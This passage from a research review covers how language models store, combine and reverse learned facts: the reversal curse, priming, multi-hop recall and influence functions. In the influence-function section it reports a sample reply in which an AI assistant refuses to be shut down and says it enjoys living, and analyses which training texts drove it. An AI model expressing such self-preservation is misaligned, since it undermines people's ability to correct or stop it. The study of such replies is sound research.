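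Balesni and colleagues could not say why one real fact made the difference. A possible answer comes from *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained small transformers from scratch on made-up symbols. These models could combine a new first fact with a second fact that had already served as the second step in other combined questions, but they always failed if the second fact had appeared only on its own. Llama 3 has presumably seen many texts in pretraining that start from another subject and lead to Scala, while Hay's birthplace had only ever appeared as a fact about Hay. If this is right, models should fail to combine a well-known first fact with a newly taught second one. The Scala experiments all put the new fact first, so they do not test this.

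Models are better at combining facts from pretraining, but still have trouble. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built questions that chain together facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" They kept a question only if the model correctly answered a separate question about each fact in the chain. With written reasoning switched off, three large open models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) answered 37–64% of the two-fact questions correctly from memory, and at most 12% of those with four or more facts. When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, among sixteen decoy chains, every model answered every two-fact question correctly.

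The scores from memory may overstate how well the models combine facts. Detkov and colleagues removed chains with a direct link in Wikidata between entities that were not neighbours in the chain, but some web page may still give the answer to the whole question. Putting facts in the prompt does not always make them easy to combine either. When the prompt listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, the same models could almost always name a point next to a given one, but named a point exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time.

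This problem affects knowledge editing, which changes one stored fact by adjusting a model's weights. If an edit changes who the president is, the answer to "Who is the president's spouse?" should change too. MQuAKE, a benchmark that Zexuan Zhong and colleagues published in 2023, tests edits with multi-hop questions like this one. Detkov and colleagues cite it for the finding that a model may recall the new president and know whom that person married, yet still get the combined question wrong.

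The new fact comes first here and the old one second, as in the Scala questions, so some success would not be surprising. But an edited model may have a handicap that a model learning about an invented person does not. It may have learned in pretraining to answer the whole question directly with the former president's spouse, and editing the president's name does not remove that learned answer.

### Facts that surface where they do not belong

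A new fact can also change what a model says about unrelated subjects. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 short texts, ranging from true statements to scrambled words. The last sentence of each text contained one of twelve keywords, which were colours, places, jobs and foods. The researchers trained a model on one text at a time by adding it to 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data. One text claimed that joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion. A model trained on this text completed a sentence about the colour of polluted water by saying that it is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion. It also gave vermilion as a colour for sand and human skin.

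Sun and colleagues call this priming, after a term in psychology for the way that exposure to one thing affects the response to a related one. They measure it with a set of test prompts that share the keyword's theme but have nothing to do with the text:

priming score = average over test prompts of P(keyword | prompt) after training ÷ P(keyword | prompt) before training

The score is a ratio, so 1 means no change, and it can be large even when the keyword remains very unlikely. A rise in probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand gives a score of 100, but a user would hardly ever see the difference. Sun and colleagues therefore also sampled answers, and the keyword appeared more often where the scores were higher. For some prompts, it replaced an answer the model had previously given with confidence.

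The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was in its own text before training. Training produced priming when the model had initially given the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand, and very little when the probability was higher. This held in three model families, Google's PaLM 2 and Gemma and Meta's Llama. The pattern appeared after just three presentations of a text, spaced twenty batches apart. When the researchers put the texts in the prompt instead, surprise predicted priming much less well.

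Surprising words need a bigger change to the weights before the model can reproduce them. This would explain the pattern if priming always increased as the model learned a text. The two rose together in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues say they don't yet understand the mechanism.

Priming shows that training on one fact can change a model's answers about other subjects, but what spreads is a word from the training text. The claim about joy has no bearing on sand, so the model was not applying it there. The effect was also much weaker on prompts with a different theme, such as questions about jobs after a text about a colour. Priming is therefore poor evidence that facts can spread across topics as dispositions do, though anyone who adds facts to a model has reason to test for priming.

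Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce priming. One was to rewrite the text to introduce the surprising idea in stages. For a text claiming that ripe bananas are vermilion, the new version first described a bright red-orange and then named the colour. For the 48 texts that caused the most priming, this cut the median score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama. Simple rewording and adding the text's logical consequences worked less well.

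The other method was to undo the largest 8% of the weight changes made in training. In PaLM 2, this cut the median priming score by 96% and left the model's memory of the text largely intact. The researchers found this by accident, and it is odd because pruning usually keeps the largest changes and drops the rest. They measured memory as the probability of the keyword after the exact words that preceded it in training, which is the easiest test of a learned fact. It doesn't show whether the pruned model could still answer a reworded question about the fact.

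## Pretraining: models trained from scratch and models as released

Facts learned in pretraining can also stay tied to their training form. Varied training text prevents many of these failures, but it does not teach a model to reverse a fact it has seen in only one order. Researchers have investigated whether fine-tuning itself causes the problem by training small models from scratch on invented text and by testing large released models on real facts.

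### One biography or five

In *Physics of Language Models*, a series of papers on models trained from scratch, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. A biography gives these in six sentences and starts with the name, as in "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996". They trained models of about 124 million parameters only on these biographies.

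They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and asked the same questions about the other half. The fine-tuning taught the models how to answer such questions, so a wrong answer about someone in the other half means the model could not extract the fact from what it learned in pretraining. The table shows how the results depended on the biographies.

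| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, with the six sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five differently worded, in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five with the same sentences in different random orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded, each in random order | 96.6% |

The models trained on one biography per person had memorised the text. When prompted with the biography up to a given attribute, they predicted the attribute's first token more than 99% of the time. Yet they could answer few questions, and even their 9.7% accuracy overstates their ability. They got 33% of birth dates right, probably because the date always came straight after the name. A model can also score 13.7% on the employer's city by always answering New York. A model more than five times as large, trained for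 1,350 passes through the data, did no better, and changing the fine-tuning settings didn't help.

In the capitals experiment by Jang and colleagues, rewording did little to help models answer questions in new formats. It helped much more here because the fine-tuning had already taught the models the question format.

Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed the questions about half of the people into pretraining. The models then correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with one biography per person. They first learned the facts from the questions and only later linked them to the biographies. Questions made up 80% of the training entries, a far higher share than in ordinary pretraining. Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, made up only 2% of Llama's training data.

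Varied text about some people also improved recall of others. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five reworded, shuffled biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. Adding general text from books and Wikipedia did not have this effect, so the varied text apparently has to resemble the text about the original people. If this holds for web text, a model trained on many similar pages about other people could learn to recall facts about an obscure person from a single page.

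### Where in the text a fact attaches

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to see why one biography was not enough. Probes are simple classifiers trained to read a fact from a model's internal state. They placed a probe just before each of the six attributes in a biography and tested how early the probes could predict the other attributes.

In models trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer was about 2% accurate until the word immediately before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding text rather than to the person. For Anya Briar Forger, it was as if the model had learned that someone born on October 2, 1996 who studied at MIT works for Meta. A question that gives only her name provides none of those cues. In models trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, probes could predict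 all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

Probes can detect information that a model never uses, but a second test makes this explanation more convincing. The researchers gave the models only a person's name and probed for that person's attributes. Across the different kinds of training data, the probes' accuracy closely matched the models' accuracy on questions.

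A model's recall of one attribute can also depend on another that came before it in training. In one dataset, the birth date always came before the birth city, although other parts of the biography were shuffled. Probes predicted the city much more accurately once the date had appeared. In Part 3.2 of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found the same dependence in the models' answers. When training always gave the employer before the employer's city, models fine-tuned to give both could do so in that order but often failed when asked for the city first. A model could also give a full birth date but fail when asked for only the year, because the month and day had always come before it in training.

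### Searching backwards

Part 3.2 also tested whether the models could go from attributes to names (inverse search). In the easiest version, the question gave all six attributes and asked only for the person's first name, which was one of 400. Models trained on such questions about half of the people had near-zero accuracy on the other half. Mixing the questions into pretraining did not help, and neither did a larger model with fifty times as much data.

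Even five shuffled biographies with the full name in every sentence were not enough for the model to recall the name from the attributes. The name appears in the first sentence, so the model can predict the later mentions, even those that follow attributes, by copying. Training on them therefore need not link the attributes to the name. Accuracy rose only when the researchers moved the first mention of the name to after some of the attributes, so that the model was recalling the name in the direction it had been trained.

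These results show that fine-tuning does not cause the reversal curse. They also strengthen Berglund and colleagues' finding that showing a model some facts in reverse does not teach it to reverse others, because the training questions here covered 50,000 people.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models cannot perform inverse search at all and so cannot serve as databases. Their experiments support the narrower claim that models do not learn to recall the first item from the second when items are paired at random and always appear in one order. Real facts have other connections that may help models do this, as in the hierarchy given to Gemini 1.5 Flash.

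Even in the trained direction, the models performed poorly when they had to use a fact without stating it. The researchers gave each of 100 majors a "luckiness" score and fine-tuned a model to say which of two people had the luckier major. After training on 50,000 people, it was right 53.9% of the time, compared with 50.5% for guessing. When it first wrote down the two majors, it was right 99.6% of the time. Simpler tasks were easier to learn but still took far more examples than they should. Deciding whether someone was born in an even-numbered month means sorting only twelve months into two groups, yet after training on 10,000 people the model was right only 75.9% of the time.

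### How many contexts a fact needs

The biographies vary in wording and order at once, which makes it hard to separate the effects. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) used a simpler design in *Facts in Stats*. Each of their hundred facts is a pair of symbols placed in a sequence of filler symbols. Ten templates determine the pattern of the filler, the positions of the fact, or both. The researchers varied how many templates each fact appeared in, from one to nine, and tested the model on each fact in templates where it had not appeared.

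The models always learned the facts in the templates they had trained on, though more slowly when each fact appeared in more templates. In unfamiliar templates, the results depended on how the templates differed. For some kinds, models that had seen each fact in very few templates failed however long they trained. Models that saw facts in many templates started out worse but eventually overtook the others. When training was short, an intermediate number of templates worked best.

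The failing models had enough capacity to succeed. The researchers replaced a failing model's embedding and unembedding layers, which convert tokens to and from internal states, with those of a model trained on varied data. The rest of the model could then learn from the same limited data to recall facts in new templates. Suitable weights therefore existed, but ordinary training on the limited data did not find them.

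Fine-tuning can also make pretrained facts available in a new format. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can complete prompts like "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," with "Greece". The model must infer from the examples that it should give a country, then recall which country the Parthenon is in. The researchers trained a two-layer model on text about 256 made-up subjects, in which filler symbols between each subject and its attribute indicated the type of attribute. The model learned the facts, but its accuracy on lists of bare subject-attribute pairs was near zero.

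The researchers then fine-tuned it on such lists for half the subjects, and it could answer for the other half too. Fine-tuning on lists with a few filler symbols in each pair also worked, even though the test lists had none. Since the model had never seen the held-out subjects in this format, fine-tuning must have taught it a way to retrieve facts it had already stored.

The same method failed for people with one biography each, probably because of how pretraining presented the facts. Vasudeva and colleagues generated new text at every step of pretraining, so each fact appeared with different filler and after different attributes. This resembles pretraining on reworded and shuffled biographies, after which fine-tuning on half of the people also worked for the rest.

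These models are tiny, and their training text is far more uniform than the web. Allen-Zhu and Li got similar results with larger models and biographies of millions of people, but those biographies were still formulaic. The experiments show what can keep a fact tied to its training form, but not how often this happens in a model trained on trillions of words, where a fact may appear in many contexts and alongside many related facts.

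### Celebrities, parents and Jane Austen

Released models have realistic knowledge, but outsiders rarely know what text it came from. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent in each pair and asked for the child, it was right 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son.

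The two percentages are not directly comparable because the second covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. For those pairs, the comparison is 100% against 33%. The 33% is also generous, because a question counted as a success if any of ten attempts was right.

Berglund and colleagues considered whether GPT-4 withheld names because its developers had trained it not to reveal information about individuals. They tested Llama-1 models, which had no such training, and these were also much better at naming a child's parent than a parent's child. The researchers suspect that web text rarely puts the parent's name first. But the parent's name may also be a weaker cue because it appears less often overall, and a parent may have other children, so the question can have more than one correct answer. Nobody can tell how much each explanation contributes without the training data,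 and the researchers call their conclusions tentative.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a larger gap with a novel. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. This is an extreme case, since the sentences are in the same order in every copy of a novel. GPT-4 could, however, find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number, which replaced the backward search with a forward one.

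Those tests used models from 2023. GPT-5 had a much smaller gap on Wikipedia facts, so the celebrity result is a poor guide to how current models handle well-documented facts.

### Tracing an answer to its training text

Developers can examine their own models' training data. Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated how the probability of a given reply would change if a particular passage were added to the training set. In simplified form, the estimate is

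influence = ∇log P(reply | prompt)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇log P(passage)

Each ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights to make that text more probable, and H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the trained weights. The influence is high when changes that make the passage more probable also make the reply more probable.

The researchers applied this to pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that a passage's influence fell to almost nothing when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the prompt and reply. Berglund and colleagues cite this as evidence that the reversal curse occurs in pretraining and affects translation as well as facts. This result is the most direct evidence about large models because it comes from real pretraining text, not invented facts.

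The influence of other passages depended much less on their wording. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says it enjoys living. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passages included a scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. The attitudes a model expresses may draw on training passages that share only a theme with them, even in models where a link between two phrases depends on their order. However, this is a single illustrative query, and the influence scores came from pretrained models, although a fine-tuned assistant wrote the reply.

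The method has other limits. It estimates the effect of a very small change near the trained weights, and earlier work found that such estimates poorly match the results of retraining. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss larger reorganisations during training. They also covered only some of each model's weights and searched only a fraction of the training data. A near-zero score means that a reversed passage has little immediate effect on the reply, but many such passages might still have an effect over a whole training run.

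### Producing a fact and recognising it

A model may recognise a fact that it cannot produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call this the generation–verification gap in *The Future of Facts*. They tested models from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families on closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For each fact, they asked the model to produce the answer, judge the true answer and judge a false one. The false answers were close to the truth, such as a basketball score a few points off.

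The press covers share prices more than basketball scores, and basketball scores more than lottery numbers. For the oldest and least-covered events, models could neither produce nor recognise the answers. With more coverage, they could recognise answers but not produce them reliably, and with still more they could do both. The table gives the average scores across the three topics.

| Model | Produces the answer | Judges answers correctly (chance is 50%) | Published gap, in points | Recognised, after correcting for guesses |
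|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 28 | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 63% | 33 | 26% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 39% | 39 | below chance |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 18 | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 20 | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 31 | 34% |

The published gap is wider in smaller models, but it includes lucky guesses. If a model recognises a share *k* of the facts and guesses on the rest, it will judge *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 of the answers correctly. The last column gives the value of *k* implied by this formula, which Davidson and colleagues do not calculate. For every model except Nano, *k* is within four points of the share of answers the model can produce. On these averages, guessing could explain the whole gap and its growth in smaller models. Nano's gap is not evidence of recognition, since its judgements were worse than chance and it refused to answer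 many of the questions.

The averages may hide a real gap between producing and recognising facts in particular topics. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. After the same correction, it recognised about 68% of the scores.

Davidson and colleagues also fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts. The models could judge answers well above chance when they could produce almost none of them, and this gap usually closed with more training. Further training on unrelated facts quickly destroyed the ability to produce the answers, while recognition declined more slowly. After being trained on a changed answer to a fact, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as true.

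The released models showed a trace of this. When asked about the American pop chart, they were more likely to accept a wrong song that had held the same position in a neighbouring week than one picked at random from the top ten.

These experiments do not show how the gap depends on scale in pretraining. The models learned the invented facts in fine-tuning, and Davidson and colleagues say that no one has yet tested this directly in pretraining. The smaller released models are also distilled, meaning they learned partly by imitating larger ones, so they differ from the larger ones in more than size. Press coverage is only a rough guide to how often a fact appeared in the training data.

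Davidson and colleagues found that raising the released models' reasoning effort from low to medium hardly changed the share of these answers they got right. Reasoning may have helped GPT-5 on reversed Wikipedia questions by letting it guess and check, but a share index has too many possible closing values for that to be much use here.

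## Theory and model internals: why a memorised fact fails to transfer

A model usually fails to reverse a fact because training did not build the link that the question needs. If a model recalls two new facts perfectly but cannot combine them, the links exist, and the problem seems to be where the model stores them. Researchers have tested these explanations by changing what models predict during training and by moving information between the layers of a trained model.

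### What one sentence trains

Treat each word of "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" as one token. Training on the sentence then lowers a sum of eight terms, and the last two teach the model what Hawthorne composed:

− log P(Abyssal | Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of)

− log P(Melodies | Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal)

To answer the reversed question, the model needs a high value for

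P(Uriah | The composer of Abyssal Melodies is)

and none of the eight terms contains it. If A is the composer and B the work, training raises P(B | A), while the question needs P(A | B). Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, trace the curse to this mismatch.

Bayes' rule connects the two quantities, P(A | B) = P(B | A) · P(A) / P(B). Suppose there are thirty composers and thirty works, all equally likely. Once P(B | A) rises to 1, the rule gives P(A | B) = 1 × (1/30) ÷ (1/30) = 1. Anyone with consistent beliefs who learns what Hawthorne composed therefore also learns who composed *Abyssal Melodies*.

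The probability of a pair (A, B) equals both P(A) · P(B | A) and P(B) · P(A | B). A language model computes each of these probabilities in a separate pass through its weights, and the training loss does not penalise disagreement between the results. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model that learns one of these factorisations does not learn the same distribution under the other.

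Reversal could still be possible despite the missing term. Both probabilities depend on the same weights, so a training step that raises one could raise the other. In very simple models it does not. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a one-layer transformer whose weights amount to a table, with a row for each token the model reads and a column for each token it might predict. Training on "A is B" strengthens the cell in row A and column B. The reversed question depends on the cell in row B and column A, which training barely changes. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the forward probability approaches 1 while the reverse probability never rises above random guessing. In experiments, transformers with several layers also failed to reverse facts, even when the training data gave other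 pairs in both orders.

Wang and Sun found a setting in which ordinary transformers learn to reverse facts. They represented each entity with its own single vector instead of a name made of words. The models trained on facts in both directions about one group of entities and in one direction about another, and were then tested on the missing direction. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, was between 0.81 and 0.98. A model that always ranked the correct answer first would score 1, and one that guessed among thousands of entities would score close to 0. The reported scores are a little inflated because they are each model's best result on the test questions over a very long training run. Still, these models had the standard design and training objective, so predicting text from left to right does not by itself rule out reversal.

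### Supplying the missing direction

If the curse comes from the missing P(A | B), adding it to training should remove the curse. Lv and colleagues tested this on GLM, a family of models that can train by ordinary next-token prediction or by blank infilling, in which the model fills in a hidden stretch of text from the words on both sides. When the hidden stretch is a name at the start of a sentence, the model has to predict it from the description that follows.

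They also adapted Llama, which normally attends only to earlier tokens. During fine-tuning, they let it attend in both directions and hid 15% of the tokens for it to predict. Half of the training steps still used ordinary next-token prediction, which kept the model able to write normal text.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, kept next-token prediction and changed the training text instead. Reverse training adds a backward copy of every document. The Hawthorne sentence becomes "Melodies Abyssal of composer the is Hawthorne Uriah" when reversed word by word, or "Abyssal Melodies of composer the is Uriah Hawthorne" when names are kept whole. Another version cuts the text into random segments and reverses their order.

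Both teams fine-tuned models on the name-first celebrity facts from *The Reversal Curse*. The table shows how often the models produced the right answer.

| Study | Model | Fine-tuning method | Trained direction | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | GLM, 2 billion parameters | Next-token prediction | 69% | 0% |
| | | Blank infilling | 72% | 88% |
| | Llama, 13 billion | Next-token prediction | 59% | 0% |
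| | | Attention in both directions, some tokens hidden | 66% | 72% |
| Golovneva and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | Next-token prediction | 80% | 0% |
| | | Reverse training, names whole | 79% | 90% |
| | | Reverse training, random segments | 78% | 99% |

The GLM comparison is the cleanest test of the cause because the model, sentences and training settings were the same in both runs. The change of objective must therefore explain the rise from 0% to 88%, and a lack of capacity or data cannot be the main cause of the failure. Gains were much smaller outside the celebrity data. Lv and colleagues' method raised Llama's score on maths problems that ask for an unknown input from 5.3% to 6.5%. It raised Llama's score on English-to-Chinese translation from 63% to 69% after training on Chinese-to-English examples, but Llama already scored 51% before fine-tuning.

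Reverse training also shows that the two entities have to appear in the right order, but the words between them can change. A model that has seen the title before the composer only in a scrambled sentence can still answer a question in normal English.

Reverse training must also keep each name in one piece for the model to recall it in full. Golovneva and colleagues repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's inverse search, giving the model all six attributes and asking for the name. Ordinary training failed again. Reverse training with whole names gave 99% accuracy on full names but only 0.3% on surnames alone, because the model had to produce the first name before it could reach the surname. Word-by-word reversal gave 0% on full names but 99% on surnames, because a reversed name starts with the surname. No version could find the name from a birth date alone, because the name comes after all the attributes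 in a reversed biography and the model attaches it to all of them together.

When training puts the description before the name, the reversed question asks for the description. Lv and colleagues' methods made the correct description more probable, but the model rarely produced it. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, reverse training that kept names whole reached 6% accuracy, while reverse training with random segments, which can be long enough to hold a whole description, reached 70%.

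None of these remedies teaches a model to reverse facts in general. When Golovneva and colleagues included half of the reversed pairs in the data, a model trained the ordinary way still scored 0% on the other half, while one given reverse training that kept names whole scored 100%. Reverse training works because the backward copy of the data presents every fact in its missing direction. Adding a model's own inferences to its training data works in much the same way.

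Reverse training can also help in pretraining. Golovneva and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in both directions and asked it to name the child of a celebrity's parent. At least one of ten attempts was right for 10.4% of questions, compared with 3.9% for a model trained on twice as much text in the normal direction only. On standard benchmarks, the reverse-trained model scored about the same as a model trained on the same text without the backward copy. The researchers attribute the low celebrity scores to the model's small size and limited training.

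### How filling a blank helps with a reversed question

Masked diffusion models, which write text by starting from blanks and filling them in any order, suffer much less from the reversal curse than ordinary models. From the Hawthorne sentence, such a model learns to fill a blank before the title, but in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is …" the missing name comes after the title. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* argues that the training objective alone cannot explain why practice with one arrangement helps with the other.

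The theory covers a model with one layer. When a blank stands at position i and the title B at position j, the title adds the following amount to the score of the answer A:

α(i, j) · Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) is a stored weight that measures how strongly B supports A, and it does not depend on B's position. α(i, j) is the share of attention that the blank gives to B, which depends on their positions. Training the model to fill a blank before the title, B, raises Y(A, B). The reversed question uses the same weight, so the model also improves on it as long as the blank gives some attention to the title. The paper proves that a small training step on this weight lowers the loss on both arrangements.

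This works only if the model encodes position as a relative distance, which affects attention but doesn't change the stored weight. Older models add a vector for the absolute position to each token, which mixes position into the evidence itself. A test of this used one-layer models trained on pairs such as "d" and "D", always in that order and separated by filler. With sequences of ten and twenty tokens, models with absolute positions got 12% and 28% of reversed questions right. Rotary encoding, the relative method that most current models use, gave 43% and 56%. ALiBi, in which distance only adds to or subtracts from the attention score, gave almost 100%. Ordinary next-token models scored 0%, although they learned the trained order almost perfectly.

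The theory also makes sense of a detail in Lv and colleagues' work. Llama had never attended to later words, so to avoid confusing it, the researchers encoded a word three places after the blank as if it stood three places before it. This also gives the blank the same relation to the title as in a reversed question. Their method worked less well without this change.

Evidence from large models is less direct. The researchers fine-tuned LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, on parent-child facts stated in only one order. The probability of the correct reversed answer rose steadily but stayed below that of the forward answer. The proofs do not extend to models with many layers or explain how a model learns that "parent of" is the inverse of "child of".

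### One fact or two

In this theory, Y(A, B) and Y(B, A) are different weights. A masked model that can answer in both directions has learned two separate links, one from the title to Hawthorne and one from Hawthorne to the title, though a single sentence can teach both.

Coda-Forno and colleagues found evidence for this in larger models. They compared BERT, an older model that fills blanks using the words on both sides, with Gemma 3, which reads only from left to right. To give Gemma similar practice, they put a copy of each fact with a blank in it before the complete fact, so Gemma had to predict the missing part when it reached the complete version. The training data gave most facts in both directions, and the test covered the rest.

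They then repeated the training without ever hiding the source, the entity that comes first in the forward fact. The table shows accuracy on reversed questions. For the "simple" set, they trained small models from scratch instead of using BERT and Gemma.

| Data | Filling blanks, both sides visible | Blanked copy, left to right | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
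| Comparisons of nonsense things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Gemma still had to predict the source at the start of the second copy, but it could now copy the source from the first. Predicting the source this way did not help with reversal. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had a similar problem when every sentence of a biography repeated the person's name. To learn the reversed link, a model apparently has to produce the source when it does not appear earlier in the text.

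Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal states for a fact and its reverse, and found them far apart. A simple classifier could not reliably distinguish between the step from a fact to its reverse and the step to another fact. For Gemma, this was true even when the other fact was unrelated, while for BERT the classifier mainly confused reverses with facts about the same source. If the models had learned a general operation for reversing facts, the steps from facts to their reverses should have had something recognisable in common.

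This part of the evidence is weaker than the collapse to 0%. The classifier can detect only linear patterns, so it could miss a more complicated operation. The distances are averages over just twenty facts. BERT and Gemma also differ in size and training, so differences between them may have little to do with the two methods.

### The Identity Bridge

Ma and colleagues claim to break the reversal curse without changing the training objective or training on reversed facts. They add sentences with no new information to the training data, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and call them identity bridges because each one maps an entity to itself.

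Their proof uses a one-layer transformer much like the one Zhu and colleagues studied. After training only on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob", the model gives every candidate wife the same score when asked about Bob. Adding the identity sentences fills in the cells that link each entity to itself. Training tends towards the simplest table that fits the data, and with these cells filled, that table also links Bob to Alice. However, the model treats the two relations as inverses from the start, because its vector for "wife" is exactly the negative of its vector for "husband". Ma and colleagues defend this as an idealised version of what pretraining teaches.

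In a real language model, the plain version failed. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters on a hundred randomly paired couples, and with sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" it never learned to reverse. The version that worked had three kinds of question:

- "The name of Alice's husband is?", with the answer Bob, repeated six times.
- "The wife of Alice's husband is?", with the answer Alice.
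- "The name of Bob is?", with the answer Bob.

The test question was "The wife of Bob is?" Accuracy rose from near zero to about 50%, and a second task with parents and children gave a similar result.

This seems to conflict with the finding that reversal fails unless the model has to produce the source without seeing it. The question whose answer is "Alice" already contains her name, so the model could copy it. The model did learn to copy first, and within a few steps of training it answered "The wife of Bob is?" with "Bob" almost every time. This error became less common but never disappeared.

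However, the question that worked also refers to Bob, as "Alice's husband". If the model represents this phrase much as it represents Bob, which the other two questions encourage, then the question indirectly trains it on "the wife of Bob is Alice". The Identity Bridge and the masking results are then compatible. In both, the model has to be trained to produce the source from the other entity, and Ma and colleagues show that this training can be far less direct than a reversed sentence. They literally used no reversed facts, as they claim, but their data includes the word "wife" with the right answer for every couple.

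The experiment does not show that the model learned a rule, because every couple in the test had its own bridge sentences. A stronger test would leave some couples without them. The 50% result also depends on the setup. Weight decay is a setting that shrinks the weights during training, and the main experiments used the value that scored best on the reversal test. Other values gave between 12% and 50%. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers and about 10% when they were three tokens long.

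### Names and concepts

Wang and Sun offer an explanation for the effect of name length. Their models could reverse facts when each entity had a vector of its own, but when they replaced the vectors with two-token names, accuracy fell to 0.0%. They see this as a case of the binding problem, a long-standing question in cognitive science about how a brain or network combines scattered information into a single concept. In their view, transformers fail to bind the information about an entity in two ways.

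One reason a memorised fact can fail to transfer is that the model represents the same entity inconsistently. A transformer encodes the name "Uriah Hawthorne" in its early layers when the name appears in the input, but constructs it in its late layers when the name is the answer. If these two representations are largely unrelated, learning about Hawthorne as a subject does not help the model name him as an answer.

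The other is entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs what the model has learned about another. Let a and b be the model's internal vectors for two entities, and α and β the activations that their names produce in the layer before. A training step of size η that tries to adjust both vectors changes a by

Δa = − η ‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η (α · β) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the change that a needs. The second is a change meant for b, and its size depends on how much the activations of the two names overlap. The changes for two people called Uriah would therefore interfere with each other, and the distortion builds up with each layer.

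To test for inconsistency, the researchers trained a model to predict the internal vector of the answer instead of its words. The same layers that recognise a name when the model reads it also produce this vector, so an entity has the same representation in both roles. The model could now reverse facts, but accuracy fell with model depth and with the number of entities sharing a first or last name, as the formula suggests. In the deeper models, it dropped to almost zero when twenty entities shared each name. Accuracy was much higher with an added memory layer, which in effect gives each distinct name its own slot. The same layer had no effect in an ordinary transformer, so inconsistency seems to be the main obstacle.

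These experiments show that reversal becomes possible once both problems are gone, but not that either problem causes the failures in GPT-3 or Llama. Wang and Sun describe the explanation as a conjecture. Their design also relies on knowing in advance where in the network each concept forms, and the memory layer assumes that every entity has exactly one name, so it would hinder learning about a person with two. In Zhu and colleagues' work, other transformers failed to reverse facts even when each entity was a single token, so longer names cannot explain every failure.

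Wang and Sun show that a model able to reverse facts can use this ability to solve arithmetic puzzles from memory. A model that has stored "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z" in its weights can add 5 and 3, but it must then reverse "8 equals Z" to record that Z equals 8. They built puzzles of this kind with about 400 to 6,500 facts. Their modified model did better from memory than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of early 2025, did with the facts in the prompt. Ordinary transformers could not solve the puzzles from memory.

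### Knowing two facts without using them

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, use the term Knowing–Using Gap for a model's failure to use facts it can recall. They fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. The facts were real, but the models could answer only about 4–6% of questions about them before fine-tuning.

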